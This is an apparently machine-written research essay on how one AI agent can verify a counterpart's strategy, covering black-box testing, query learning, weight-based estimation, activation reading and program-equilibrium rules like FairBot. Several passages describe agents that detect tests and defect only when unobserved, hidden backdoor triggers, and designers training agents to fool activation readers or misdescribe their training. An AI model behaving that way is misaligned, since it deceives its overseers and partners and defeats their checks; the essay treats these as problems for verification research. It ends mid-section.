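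Black-box testing assumes that the tests resemble the real encounters. A conditional cooperator's action depends on who its partner is, so tests with a stand-in only show how it treats the stand-in. If the tested agent reads its partners' weights, the real partner has to supply its own weights in every test.

The mix of situations can also change after testing. Hilton (2025) warns in *Low probability estimation* that failures too rare for random sampling to find can then become much more common. An agent that defects only on million-dollar deals will look safe in tests with few such deals, then defect on the first one it gets. The partner can test large deals separately, since the 3/n limit also applies within a single kind of situation, but it has to know which kinds need separate tests.

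### Recovering a strategy by asking questions

In a repeated game, a partner can do better than random testing by choosing each test based on the answers to earlier ones. Dana Angluin published the standard method, usually called L*, in 1987. It recovers a state machine from two kinds of question. In the first, the partner asks what the agent does after a particular history, which a single run can answer. In the second, the partner asks whether a proposed machine is correct and, if it isn't, for a history on which it fails.

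Five runs are enough for the learner to propose the right machine for either tit-for-tat or grim:

| Counterpart's moves so far | Tit-for-tat | Grim |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Defected | Defect | Defect |
| Defected, cooperated | Cooperate | Defect |
| Defected, defected | Defect | Defect |

The first three rows show at least two states, one for each action. The last two rows show where each move leads from the defecting state. The learner treats two histories as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation after which the agent acts differently. Each failed proposal reveals at least one missing state, so a machine with 15 states needs at most 14 corrections. If every correcting history has at most 15 moves, the learner needs at most about 10,000 runs. Crayton's simpler search needed 256 queries to recover all eight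 of its small machines.

Nobody can directly check whether a proposed machine matches a network, so Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav use a practical substitute. They divide the network's possible hidden states into a few regions, which gives a rough second machine, and compare it with the learner's proposal. Where the two machines disagree on a history, they run the network on it. If the proposal was wrong, the learner gets its correction, and if the regions were too coarse, the method splits them further. The method requires access to the network's activations as well as its outputs.

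A designer can still hide a state. For example, an agent might play tit-for-tat but defect forever if its partner opens with one particular sequence of 30 moves. Its state machine has only 33 states, but a partner that can only run the agent may have to try about a billion openings to find that sequence. Such a trigger is of little use to the designer unless something makes the partner play the sequence. A trigger in a message is more practical because the designer can arrange for someone to send it.

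Query learning also needs a short list of possible inputs, an agent whose actions are not random, and a way to reset the agent to its starting state before each run. Anyone who holds the weights can reset a network at will, but an agent on its owner's server may keep a record of every query, so a partner may be unable to reset it. An agent that negotiates in ordinary language has no short list of inputs, so a partner has to go back to sampling.

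### Agents that recognize a test

An agent that can tell tests from real encounters can cooperate during tests and defect otherwise. If it recognizes a share s of the tests and behaves well in those, only n(1 − s) of the n tests count, and the upper limit on the defection rate rises to 3/[n(1 − s)]. At s = 0.9, ruling out a defection rate above one in a million takes 30 million tests instead of 3 million. At s = 1, no number of tests is enough, and the partner usually doesn't know s.

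Recent language models do recognize tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* discusses Anthropic's work on the same phenomenon in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. These findings do not show that either model would have behaved worse outside a test. But a designer who wants a defector could build on this ability by training a model to defect only when it believes it is not being tested.

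Reading the reasoning such an agent writes down before acting is becoming a less dependable way to catch it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Small networks are easier to test under realistic conditions. Crayton's networks have so few inputs that a test can reproduce a real game exactly. A convincing test of how a language model would behave in a million-dollar deal needs realistic documents, dates and correspondence. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A partner in 2026 can fake the date, but perhaps not everything else that would be different in 2032.

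As Kabra and colleagues note, Draguns and colleagues showed in 2024 that cryptography can hide a backdoor's trigger so well that no efficient method can set the backdoor off without the designer's secret key. The weights might still look odd, but nobody without the key could use testing to find out what the oddity does. Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors, by contrast, cannot be found by reading the weights.

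### Calculating instead of sampling

A partner with the weights might avoid sampling altogether. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, has made this its main goal. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) propose the matching sampling principle in *Competing with sampling*. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, state it as the claim that, for any computation that starts from a random input, some "mechanistic" method estimates the average output at least as well as random sampling does. A mechanistic method derives its estimate from how the computation works rather than from trial runs, though this definition is still informal.

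A single unit shows why this could help. Suppose the unit computes relu(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal inputs (mean 0, variance 1). The weighted sum is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so a standard formula gives the unit's average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 runs on random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06, and one from 10,000 runs by about 0.006.

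The advantage is larger for rare events. If the unit's constant is −4.75, it switches on only when the weighted sum exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of about one in a million under the bell curve. If this unit caused a defection, the partner would know the defection rate without running the agent.

Deeper networks are harder because the output of a relu unit no longer follows a bell curve, and later layers combine many such outputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, handle this by carrying an approximate description of the activations through the network:

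1. They describe the inputs by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the covariances, which record how pairs of values vary together. Higher orders measure departures from a bell curve, and are zero for the inputs.
2. At each weight matrix, they calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the values going in.
3. At each layer of relu units, they approximate the new cumulants with a series, and drop the terms beyond a chosen order K.
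4. At the output, the first-order cumulants are the estimated averages.

Raising K makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks but takes more computation. Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of width n and fixed depth, their best method reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU.

In networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each, the method was around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight, it began to do worse than sampling at K = 4. Each layer adds approximation error, which later layers carry forward.

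Wu and colleagues also estimated how often an output would cross a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 runs, their method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error under 30% of the true probability. A partner would need about 1.7 million tests without a defection to show that defection was at least that rare. The method outperformed every alternative Wu and colleagues tried until the events were nearly 100 times rarer.

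### Why this does not yet work on a counterpart

All of these networks had random, untrained weights, and the method's guarantees depend on that. A designer, by contrast, builds in a defection on purpose. Wu and colleagues name trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary as open problems, and expect both to require a record of how the weights were trained or selected. A dishonest designer could withhold or falsify that record.

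*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the finished system might work. The system would monitor training, detect each piece of structure the model acquires, and use that structure to improve its estimate. It could then estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure that had not occurred in any sample.

That system is a long way off, judging by how little of a trained network anyone fully understands. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32. Researchers put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and did not succeed. Crayton's trained networks were larger, but the language model that read them only had to recover a small state machine, not explain how the weights produce it.

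The calculation also needs a mathematical description of the inputs. This is easy to give when they follow a bell curve, but nobody has a formula for the messages, offers and documents that a negotiating agent will receive.

In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd launched a competition on this problem, the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each unit within a fixed amount of computation. The program may use sampling, calculation or both. In the first phase, the networks had 32 layers of 256 units, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that variations of sampling tended to do best. The organizers then made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to make calculation more competitive. The second phase closed on October 17, 2026, and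 the winners were due to be announced in mid-November.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the first phase, includes a calculation-only entry that cut the error of one version of ARC's method by 77% at 32 layers but was still about eight times less accurate than a carefully designed sampling rule. Some sampling entries save computation in a way that would risk missing defectors. One runs about 1,000 samples, then ignores every unit that never switched on. This has little effect on an estimate of the average, but a unit that switches on once in a million runs has a 99.9% chance of being ignored.

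ARC had hoped to prove that calculation can always strictly beat sampling, a stronger claim than its matching sampling principle. Sampling's squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over all N grows without limit. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic method whose squared errors shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Hilton and colleagues found such methods for several problems, including estimating what fraction of all possible answers solves a random 3-SAT logic puzzle. But in December 2026 they published a counterexample to the general conjecture, found by an internal OpenAI model. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle.

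A method that only matches the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for a partner worried about rare triggers. If an event's probability is below 1/N, always guessing zero has a smaller squared error on average than estimating from N random runs, so a method could match sampling by reporting that no rare defection exists. Wu and colleagues' method does much better than sampling on rare events, which is more useful to such a partner, but this result has not yet been shown for any trained network.

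### Reading activations

Reading activations falls between testing and calculation because the partner runs the agent but looks at more than its output. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, in which a language model takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues trained such readers on a much wider range of tasks and called them Activation Oracles. According to Kabra and colleagues, this variety was the main reason the readers could handle tasks unlike those they were trained on. The best readers audited models as well as existing methods with internal access did. This included detecting emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in general.

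Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use no labeled answers. They train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in writing and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The better the rebuilt activation matches the original, the more information the description must contain. An automated investigator was better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model when it used these descriptions than when it used the alternatives, even without the model's training data. However, the training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than truthful descriptions, so a description could be misleading when read as ordinary language and still help the second copy rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore check their main findings with other methods.

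Every method of this kind requires running the agent on the right input. The honest agent and the defector described earlier share one hidden unit, relu(v − 100), and behave differently only on deals worth more than $100. On any deal up to $100, the unit's activation is zero in both agents, so the activations don't reveal the difference. On a $150 deal, the activation is 50 in both, and only the output weights determine what each agent does.

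If the partner has the right input, it can simply run the agent and see whether it defects, so activations add little for a single decision. They are more useful when the defection lies several steps ahead, because an agent that is planning to cheat later may already represent the plan. A broad disposition is also easier to find than a narrow trigger, since it may affect activations on many ordinary inputs. That is probably why Activation Oracles can detect emergent misalignment, but this success doesn't show that they would detect an agent that is honest on every deal but one.

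Activation readers can also correct for the main weakness of testing, the agent's ability to recognize tests. As in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a partner could use activations to find the tests that the agent recognized, then count only the rest toward the 3/n limit. This works only if the activation reader rarely misses such recognition. A designer who knows how the reader works could train the agent until its activations look harmless, just as a designer can adjust weights to satisfy a detector.

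Anthropic's interpretability team now works mostly on methods of this kind. It used to aim for a complete account of a network's mechanisms, but has turned to research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey thinks translating internal activity into text is tractable, and Anthropic already uses it to monitor its deployed models. But he does not think these tools are reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defense. A partner reading a stranger's agent is in a weaker position than Anthropic, which has full access to its own models and no reason to disguise them from itself.

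### Asking a model what its training changed

Diff Interpretation Tuning, which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025, does not require finding an input that triggers the behavior. It trains a model to describe, in ordinary language, how its weights changed during further training. Goel and colleagues demonstrated it on hidden behaviors and new knowledge added by that training. It could therefore suit a counterpart built from a public model, since the partner can subtract the original weights.

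Diff Interpretation Tuning relies on the modified model's own description of how it was changed, whereas the Weight Oracle examines a network from outside. A dishonest designer could therefore train the model to describe itself falsely. Even an accurate description of ordinary changes is not evidence that the model has described every change.

### Which method suits which case

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it predicts | Rare triggers | Ease of evasion |
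|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box tests | Inputs and outputs | About 3/p runs to rule out a defection rate of p | How often the agent defects in situations like the tests | Usually misses any that occur less than once in n tests | Easy for an agent that recognizes tests |
| State-machine extraction | Runs from a fresh start, and preferably activations | Up to thousands of runs for a small machine | The action after every history | Misses them until some run contradicts the proposed machine | Possible with a long trigger sequence |
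| Calculation from weights | Weights, a description of the inputs and probably the training record | Equivalent to thousands of runs in ARC's tests | Average behavior and the probability of rare events | Accurate for some random networks, unproven for trained ones | Unknown |
| Activation reading | Activations on chosen inputs | One run per input, plus a trained reader | Plans, dispositions and recognition of tests | Usually needs the trigger to be present | Possible for a designer who can train against the reader |
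| Weight reading | Weights, and sometimes the original model | One reading, plus the cost of building the reader | Signs of tampering, or the full strategy of a small network | Can find them without the trigger, but not reliably | Possible for a designer who can try versions against the reader |

For many small deals, black-box testing is the best choice. A few hundred runs take little compute, a betrayal does little harm, and the partner can keep counting defections once the real encounters begin. If the counterpart might recognize tests, the partner should also ask to read its activations.

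Weights and tests complement each other. For a small agent in a repeated game, the partner can extract a state machine by querying the agent, then use the weights to look for states that the queries missed. In the example with relu(v − 100), random tests on small deals could not distinguish the honest agent from the defector. But the weights show that something changes at $100, and one run at $150 then identifies the agent.

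Large language models that handle rare, very large deals are the hardest case. Testing takes too many runs, the agent may recognize the tests, and no one can yet calculate its behavior from the weights. A partner could combine evidence from several methods, but the errors may not be independent, because the same designer may have prepared for each method. It is safer to leave the final decision to a small network that a verifier can check, or to split the deal into parts. If splitting reduces the loss from a betrayal from 10,000 to 100, the number of clean tests needed falls from about 15,000 to 153, provided the agent can't wait until the last part to defect.

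## Decision rules for two agents that read each other

When two agents inspect each other, the reasoning is circular because each agent's action depends on its prediction of the other's. Even perfect prediction doesn't resolve this, since the predictions could be correct with both agents cooperating or both defecting.

Tennenholtz's identical-program test requires no prediction because it only compares two files, but it rejects every partner that isn't an exact copy. Later rules rely on a proof, a simulation, a measure of similarity or a direct response to the other agent's weights. They differ in what an agent must learn from reading its partner, and in how they fail when the agent misreads it.

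### Proving that the other agent will cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that its counterpart will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an agent that defects against it.

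Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, although one might expect both searches to fail because each program's choice depends on the other's. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen in a version of this case, and about 95% predicted defection. The programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X.

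Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The first FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so if B is provable, A is true. In the same way, if A is provable, B is true. Both facts follow directly from the programs.
2. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove A and can prove B. By step 1, if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are both true.
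3. Step 2 has the form "if X is provable, then X is true", where X is "A and B". By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable.
4. Each FairBot finds the proof it was looking for and cooperates.

Löb's theorem has a short proof, which uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If Ψ is provable, then both agents cooperate." Suppose Ψ is provable. The formal system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. Together, these give a proof that both agents cooperate, and both do so when they find it. So if Ψ is provable, both agents cooperate, which is what Ψ states. This reasoning is itself a proof of Ψ, so both agents cooperate without having to work through an endless chain of predictions.

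The result depends on what the agents look for. Critch and colleagues also consider an agent that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its counterpart will defect. Two such agents defect against each other if their searches are long enough, even though each seems more generous and never exploits anyone. The argument is the same, with defection in place of cooperation. If their searches are very short, neither finds the proof and both cooperate. Better reading can therefore prevent cooperation between agents that cooperate by default. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that expect to become more transparent to start requiring evidence of cooperation before they do.

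Real programs can't search forever, so *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* limits FairBot to proofs of at most k characters. It proves that two of these bounded FairBots still cooperate if k is large enough. The two agents can have different code and different limits, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof within its limit that the other will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can also use different programming languages and, with some restrictions, different formal systems.

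FairBot also cooperates with an agent that cooperates with everyone, earning 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which also requires proof that the counterpart would defect against an agent that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators. This defection also protects conditional cooperators when reading a counterpart takes resources. An agent that cooperates without reading saves those resources, but it earns nothing among PrudentBots, so it can't spread.

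The practical obstacle is finding the proofs. A program that tries every possible text in order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that two agents could try the known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. This shortcut helps when both programs are short and written with that proof in mind. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* warns that proving anything about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible. Current verifiers can settle claims about a network's behavior in every situation only if it has no more than a few thousand weights, and FairBot needs a proof about how the network responds to an agent that is also examining it.

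### Simulating the other agent

An agent can also run a copy of its counterpart to see what it does. If both agents do this, each simulation starts another one inside it, without end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) stops this regress by having the agent cooperate with a small probability ε without looking at its counterpart. Otherwise, the agent simulates the counterpart's response to it and copies that action.

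When two of these agents meet, each program in the chain has a chance ε of ending it. The chance that the chain reaches n simulations is (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. With ε = 0.05, an encounter involves 19 simulations on average, and about 0.6% of encounters involve 100 or more. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that was running it copies that action, and so on back to the original agent. Both agents therefore always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the rule to tit-for-tat, with the simulation taking the place of the previous round.

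A counterpart can't gain by switching to another program if ε is small enough. With the usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and ε = 0.05, a counterpart that always defects earns 1.2 instead of 3. A counterpart that defects with a small probability x gains about 2x, because each defection earns 5 instead of 3. But it also loses about 3 × 0.95x, because the other agent copies its defections 95% of the time. The loss is at least as large as the gain when ε is at most 1/3.

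When S = 0, the random cooperation lowers the agent's payoff against a defector only from 1 to 0.95. When S = −100, it lowers the payoff to −4.05. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises that payoff to 0.90, but two such agents then need about 1,000 simulations on average. The rule therefore needs more computation when the stakes are high.

The rule suits neural networks because the agent can run its counterpart without understanding it. It also avoids the main weakness of black-box testing, because the simulation gives the counterpart the input it would receive in the real encounter, including its real partner's program. The rule fails if the counterpart can tell a simulation from a real encounter, or if its behavior depends on something the simulation can't reproduce, such as a private memory.

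The simulating agent and FairBot also cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) considers whether different cooperative programs cooperate with one another, and for this pair the answer follows from Löb's theorem. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulating agent will cooperate. The simulating agent either copies FairBot or cooperates outright, so in that case it cooperates too. Thus if the simulating agent's cooperation is provable, it cooperates, and by Löb's theorem its cooperation is provable.

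With three or more agents, each has to simulate several others, and the number of simulations can grow exponentially. With three agents and ε = 0.05, each program starts 1.9 simulations on average, so about 600 programs are running ten levels down. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by giving every program the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation are allowed. Each simulated copy receives a shortened sequence that allows fewer levels, so the process must stop. The programs can then support any achievable payoffs that give every player more than its guaranteed minimum, which is a wider range of outcomes than they can support without the shared sequence.

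### Measuring how similar the agents are

Proof and simulation both require an agent to find out what its counterpart will do. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* shows that two agents can cooperate knowing only a single number, a noisy measure of how different they are. A trusted third party could supply this number, or the agents could infer it from signs such as a shared code base.

In the simplest example, cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1. Each agent has a threshold θ and cooperates if the difference it observes is at most θ. That difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The table shows what happens when the second agent keeps its threshold at 1 and the first lowers its own:

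| First agent's threshold | First agent cooperates | Second agent cooperates | First agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |

If the first agent lowers its threshold, it defects more but also becomes less similar to its counterpart, which then defects more too. The first agent loses overall, so two thresholds of 1 are an equilibrium. Two agents that share any threshold between 0 and 1 are also in equilibrium, although they cooperate less often, and so are two agents that always defect.

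Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues then tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation. They made the Prisoner's Dilemma harder by replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with two complicated functions, each with ten inputs and three outputs. A network's payoff depended on how close both networks came to these functions, and was −5 for mutual defection and −1 for full mutual cooperation. Each network had 8,964 weights and received the noisy difference as an extra input.

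The networks took turns improving against each other. When they started from random weights, none of the 26 runs reached cooperation. If the counterpart doesn't yet reward similarity, the best response is to defect, so neither network gains by starting to reward it.

The solution was to pretrain each network separately on two easier tasks, playing well against a copy of itself and against random networks. This taught it to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect when it was large. When the pretrained networks trained against each other, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The networks had cooperated almost fully after pretraining but cooperated less after training against each other.

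These partly cooperative outcomes seem to be equilibria, at least locally. Oesterheld and colleagues made 10,000 small random changes to each network, and in all but one of the successful runs, no change raised that network's payoff.

This experiment measured the difference between two networks as the average distance between their outputs on a set of sample inputs, not by comparing their weights. Such a measure has the same weakness as black-box testing, since an agent could match its partner on the sample inputs and defect elsewhere. The networks in the experiment had little opportunity to do this, because the comparison used the same 50 input vectors that determined the payoffs.

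### Responding directly to the other agent's weights

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) removes the reader and makes each agent's action a direct function of both agents' parameters. In the paper's simplest model, each agent has one adjustable number between −5 and 5, θ₁ for the first agent and θ₂ for the second. The first agent cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂) and the second with probability σ(θ₂ + γθ₁), where σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 1/2. The constant γ, called the coupling, sets how strongly each agent responds to the other's number.

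Each agent learns by repeatedly adjusting its own number in the direction that raises its own payoff. Suppose both numbers start near zero, so that both agents cooperate about half the time. If the first agent raises θ₁ by a small amount d, its own probability of cooperating rises by d/4 and the second agent's rises by γd/4. These changes have opposite effects on the first agent's payoff:

- Cooperating more itself changes its payoff by (R + S − T − P)/2 per unit of probability. With the usual payoffs, this is −1.5.
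- The second agent's extra cooperation changes it by (R + T − P − S)/2 per unit, which is 3.5.

Raising θ₁ therefore pays if −1.5 + 3.5γ is above zero. For payoffs in general, the condition is

γ > (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S),

which is 3/7, or about 0.43, for the usual payoffs. Below this threshold, selfish learning leads away from cooperation, and above it, toward cooperation. In simulations of four games, the change happened close to the predicted value.

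Cooperation can be unstable even when the coupling is above the threshold. At γ = 0.7, the first agent can wait until both numbers have reached 5 and then lower its own to −5. It then cooperates 18% of the time, while the second agent still cooperates 82% of the time. The first agent earns 3.94 instead of 3, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

At γ = 1.5, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but this is partly because the agents have almost lost the ability to defect. Each agent's action depends more on its counterpart's number than on its own. An agent whose own number is −5 still cooperates 92% of the time if its counterpart's number is 5. A real designer could build an agent without this coupling, and the model doesn't explain why anyone would accept it.

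Todorov and colleagues partly addressed this question by letting agents learn the coupling too. They replaced the formula with a small neural network in which α is an agent's sensitivity to its own number and β is its sensitivity to the other's. The same threshold then applies to β/α. Learners that started with β/α = 1.5 reached cooperation, but those that started with both sensitivities at zero did not reliably find it, although the network could represent it. As in the similarity experiments, selfish learners rarely found cooperation without favorable starting values.

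### Looking ahead while learning

Opponent-shaping methods address this difficulty by changing how agents learn. The best known is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. An ordinary learner changes its weights to do better against the counterpart's current weights. A LOLA learner calculates how the counterpart's weights will change in its next learning step, and changes its own weights to do well after that step. This lets it account for the benefit of rewarding cooperation, which is that the counterpart learns to cooperate.

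LOLA uses the other agent's weights only during learning, and the finished policy doesn't need to read them. An agent trained this way is therefore protected against a stranger that defects only if its policy responds to defection. It can respond in a repeated game, where it sees earlier moves, but in a one-shot game it needs information about its counterpart before it acts. Hutter's transparent learners had this information because their programs followed Oesterheld's simulation design, with only a few numbers left to learn.

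LOLA was less reliable in larger networks. Oesterheld and colleagues tried it on the similarity task without pretraining, using 128 combinations of settings. Only six combinations led to partial cooperation in at least three of five runs. They ran the most successful combination 20 more times, and 12 runs succeeded, but only five of those were stable. LOLA also assumes that the counterpart learns in a known way, and a dishonest counterpart may not.

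### Submitting code instead of weights

If weights are hard to read, designers could agree to submit programs written in ordinary code instead. Lin and colleagues argue that a program can express the same policy much more compactly than weights can. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* adds that outsiders such as regulators and security teams can inspect and test the code, and sometimes prove facts about it.

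Language models can already read such programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave them the Python code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden. It was still right 84% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with random strings, so it was mostly following the program's logic. Strategies that made random choices were harder to predict.

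If the 12% of errors were equally common for cooperators and defectors, conditional cooperators would need to make up only about 8% of the population to break even. These results come from 2025 models, and newer ones probably do better. But the test is also easier than the problem a partner faces, because it counts a strategy that first defects in round 11 as cooperative and doesn't measure how a program would treat a partner that reads it.

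Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs for each other to read. Pairs of Kimi K2 agents played ten stages. In each stage, each agent submitted a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program received its opponent's code as input. Before writing a new program, each agent also saw its opponent's code from the previous stage. Some agents had instructions to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

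The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the agents told not to deceive were exploited only moderately. In a simulation of how the three types would spread, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable. In another game, where two players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins, the plain payoff maximizers displaced both other types. Being able to read code therefore didn't guarantee cooperation.

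It is also unclear how much the reading contributed. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they simplified into variants of tit-for-tat, which responds to past moves and works without access to code. A one-shot game would be a better test because a program would have no past moves to respond to.

Lin and colleagues used a different arrangement, in which the language model reads the opponent's code while writing its own program, but the finished program doesn't read any code. Two agents take turns revising their programs, using the results of play and automatic error checks. In three simple coordination games, the agents quickly reached the best outcome. In a harder task, where they had to meet on a grid to collect food, their performance was unstable and fell in later steps.

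Both agents wanted the same outcome in all of these tasks, so neither had anything to gain from defecting. Lin and colleagues justify sharing complete policies partly by arguing that fully cooperative agents have no reason to deceive each other. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the same procedure could easily lead to defection, because the best reply to a program that cooperates without reading the other program is a program that defects.

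### When the reading is wrong

A sound proof search never accepts a defector, though it may fail to find a proof for an honest partner. Critch and colleagues extend the rule to agents that choose their actions probabilistically. Each agent looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least q, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. If q = 0.9, the two agents cooperate with each other at least 80% of the time. Their actions can be unpredictable, but each agent still needs a certain proof of the other's minimum probability of cooperating.

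A trained reader can't simply replace the proof search. The argument from Löb's theorem works because a formal system can reason about its own proofs, and nothing guarantees that a neural network's predictions follow the same rules. Two agents with trained readers could each correctly predict that the other will defect, and both defect.

Oesterheld's rule of occasionally cooperating outright removes this second outcome, but it is sensitive to errors. Suppose each agent uses a trained reader instead of a simulation, and each prediction of the other's action is wrong with probability δ. An agent then cooperates with a probability p that satisfies

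p = ε + (1 − ε)[p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ].

Each mistaken prediction of defection causes a real defection, which the counterpart's reader may then predict correctly. The effect builds up:

| Chance that a prediction is wrong | Cooperation with ε = 0.05 | Cooperation with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 86% | 96% |
| 5% | 67% | 86% |
| 20% | 56% | 69% |

A larger ε limits the damage by shortening the chain, but it also gives more to defectors. With perfect predictions, an agent that always defects earns 1.2 against its counterpart when ε = 0.05 and 1.8 when ε = 0.2.

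Errors don't build up in this way if the reader classifies the counterpart's design instead of predicting its next action. The break-even calculation assumed this kind of rule, with each agent cooperating with any agent that its reader classifies as a conditional cooperator. The counterpart's design is fixed before they meet, so the classification doesn't depend on what either agent predicts. With a recognition rate of 80%, each agent cooperates 80% of the time, compared with 56% in the bottom row of the table. But the reader has to recognize conditional cooperators from other developers, and these agents may have quite different weights.

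Similarity-based agents can handle a noisy measure, but they need to know how noisy it is, because an agent that sets its threshold too high lets the other agent defect against it undetected. In the earlier example, both agents had a threshold of 1 because the noise could be as high as 1. Suppose the noise never exceeds 0.5. One agent can then lower its threshold to 0.5, which makes the true difference 0.5. The other agent never observes a difference above 1, so it always cooperates, while the first agent always defects and earns 4.

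Todorov and colleagues assume that each agent sees the other's parameters perfectly, and leave noisy or partial views to future work. Their formula still gives a rough estimate of the effect of a partial view. If an agent detects only a fraction f of any change in the other's number, the effective coupling falls from γ to fγ. With γ = 1.5, learning near the midpoint would still move toward cooperation as long as f was above 29%. This assumes that f is the same for every change. If a designer could find changes that increase defection without affecting what the other agent sees, f would be zero for those changes.

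### When only one agent can read

None of these rules sustains cooperation if only one agent can read the other. Suppose the first agent sees the second's weights, but the second can't see the first's. The second agent's action then can't depend on what the first will do, so the first earns more by defecting whatever it finds. If the second cooperates, it gets 0 and the first gets 5. A second agent that expects this will defect, and both will earn 1. The first agent therefore gains nothing from being able to read the second, and would do better if the second could read it too.

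Agents with unequal readers face a milder version of the same problem. A large network may be able to read a small one that can't read it back. The large network's designer may also be able to run the smaller agent's reader on many candidate defectors and submit one that passes. A designer who discloses second can likewise build an agent to defeat the first one, so two designers who rely on fallible readers should both commit to their agents before either sees the other's.

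FairBot and PrudentBot don't need this protection. Their designers can publish them in advance because no opponent designed in response can make them cooperate while it defects. Oesterheld's simulating agent is nearly as safe, since a defector can benefit only when the agent occasionally cooperates without first simulating its opponent. An agent that relies on a trained reader is safe to publish only if nobody can find a defector that the reader fails to detect.

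## Checking that the weights shown are the weights that act

All these decision rules assume that the agent a partner reads is the agent that acts. Suppose a firm discloses network A, which repeats its counterpart's last action, but then plays with the version with one constant changed, which always defects. The partner's reader is right about A, but the partner still gets the sucker payoff.

The limits on acceptable defection rates found for black-box testing apply to such switches too, and improving the reader doesn't change them.

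### What can change after the reading

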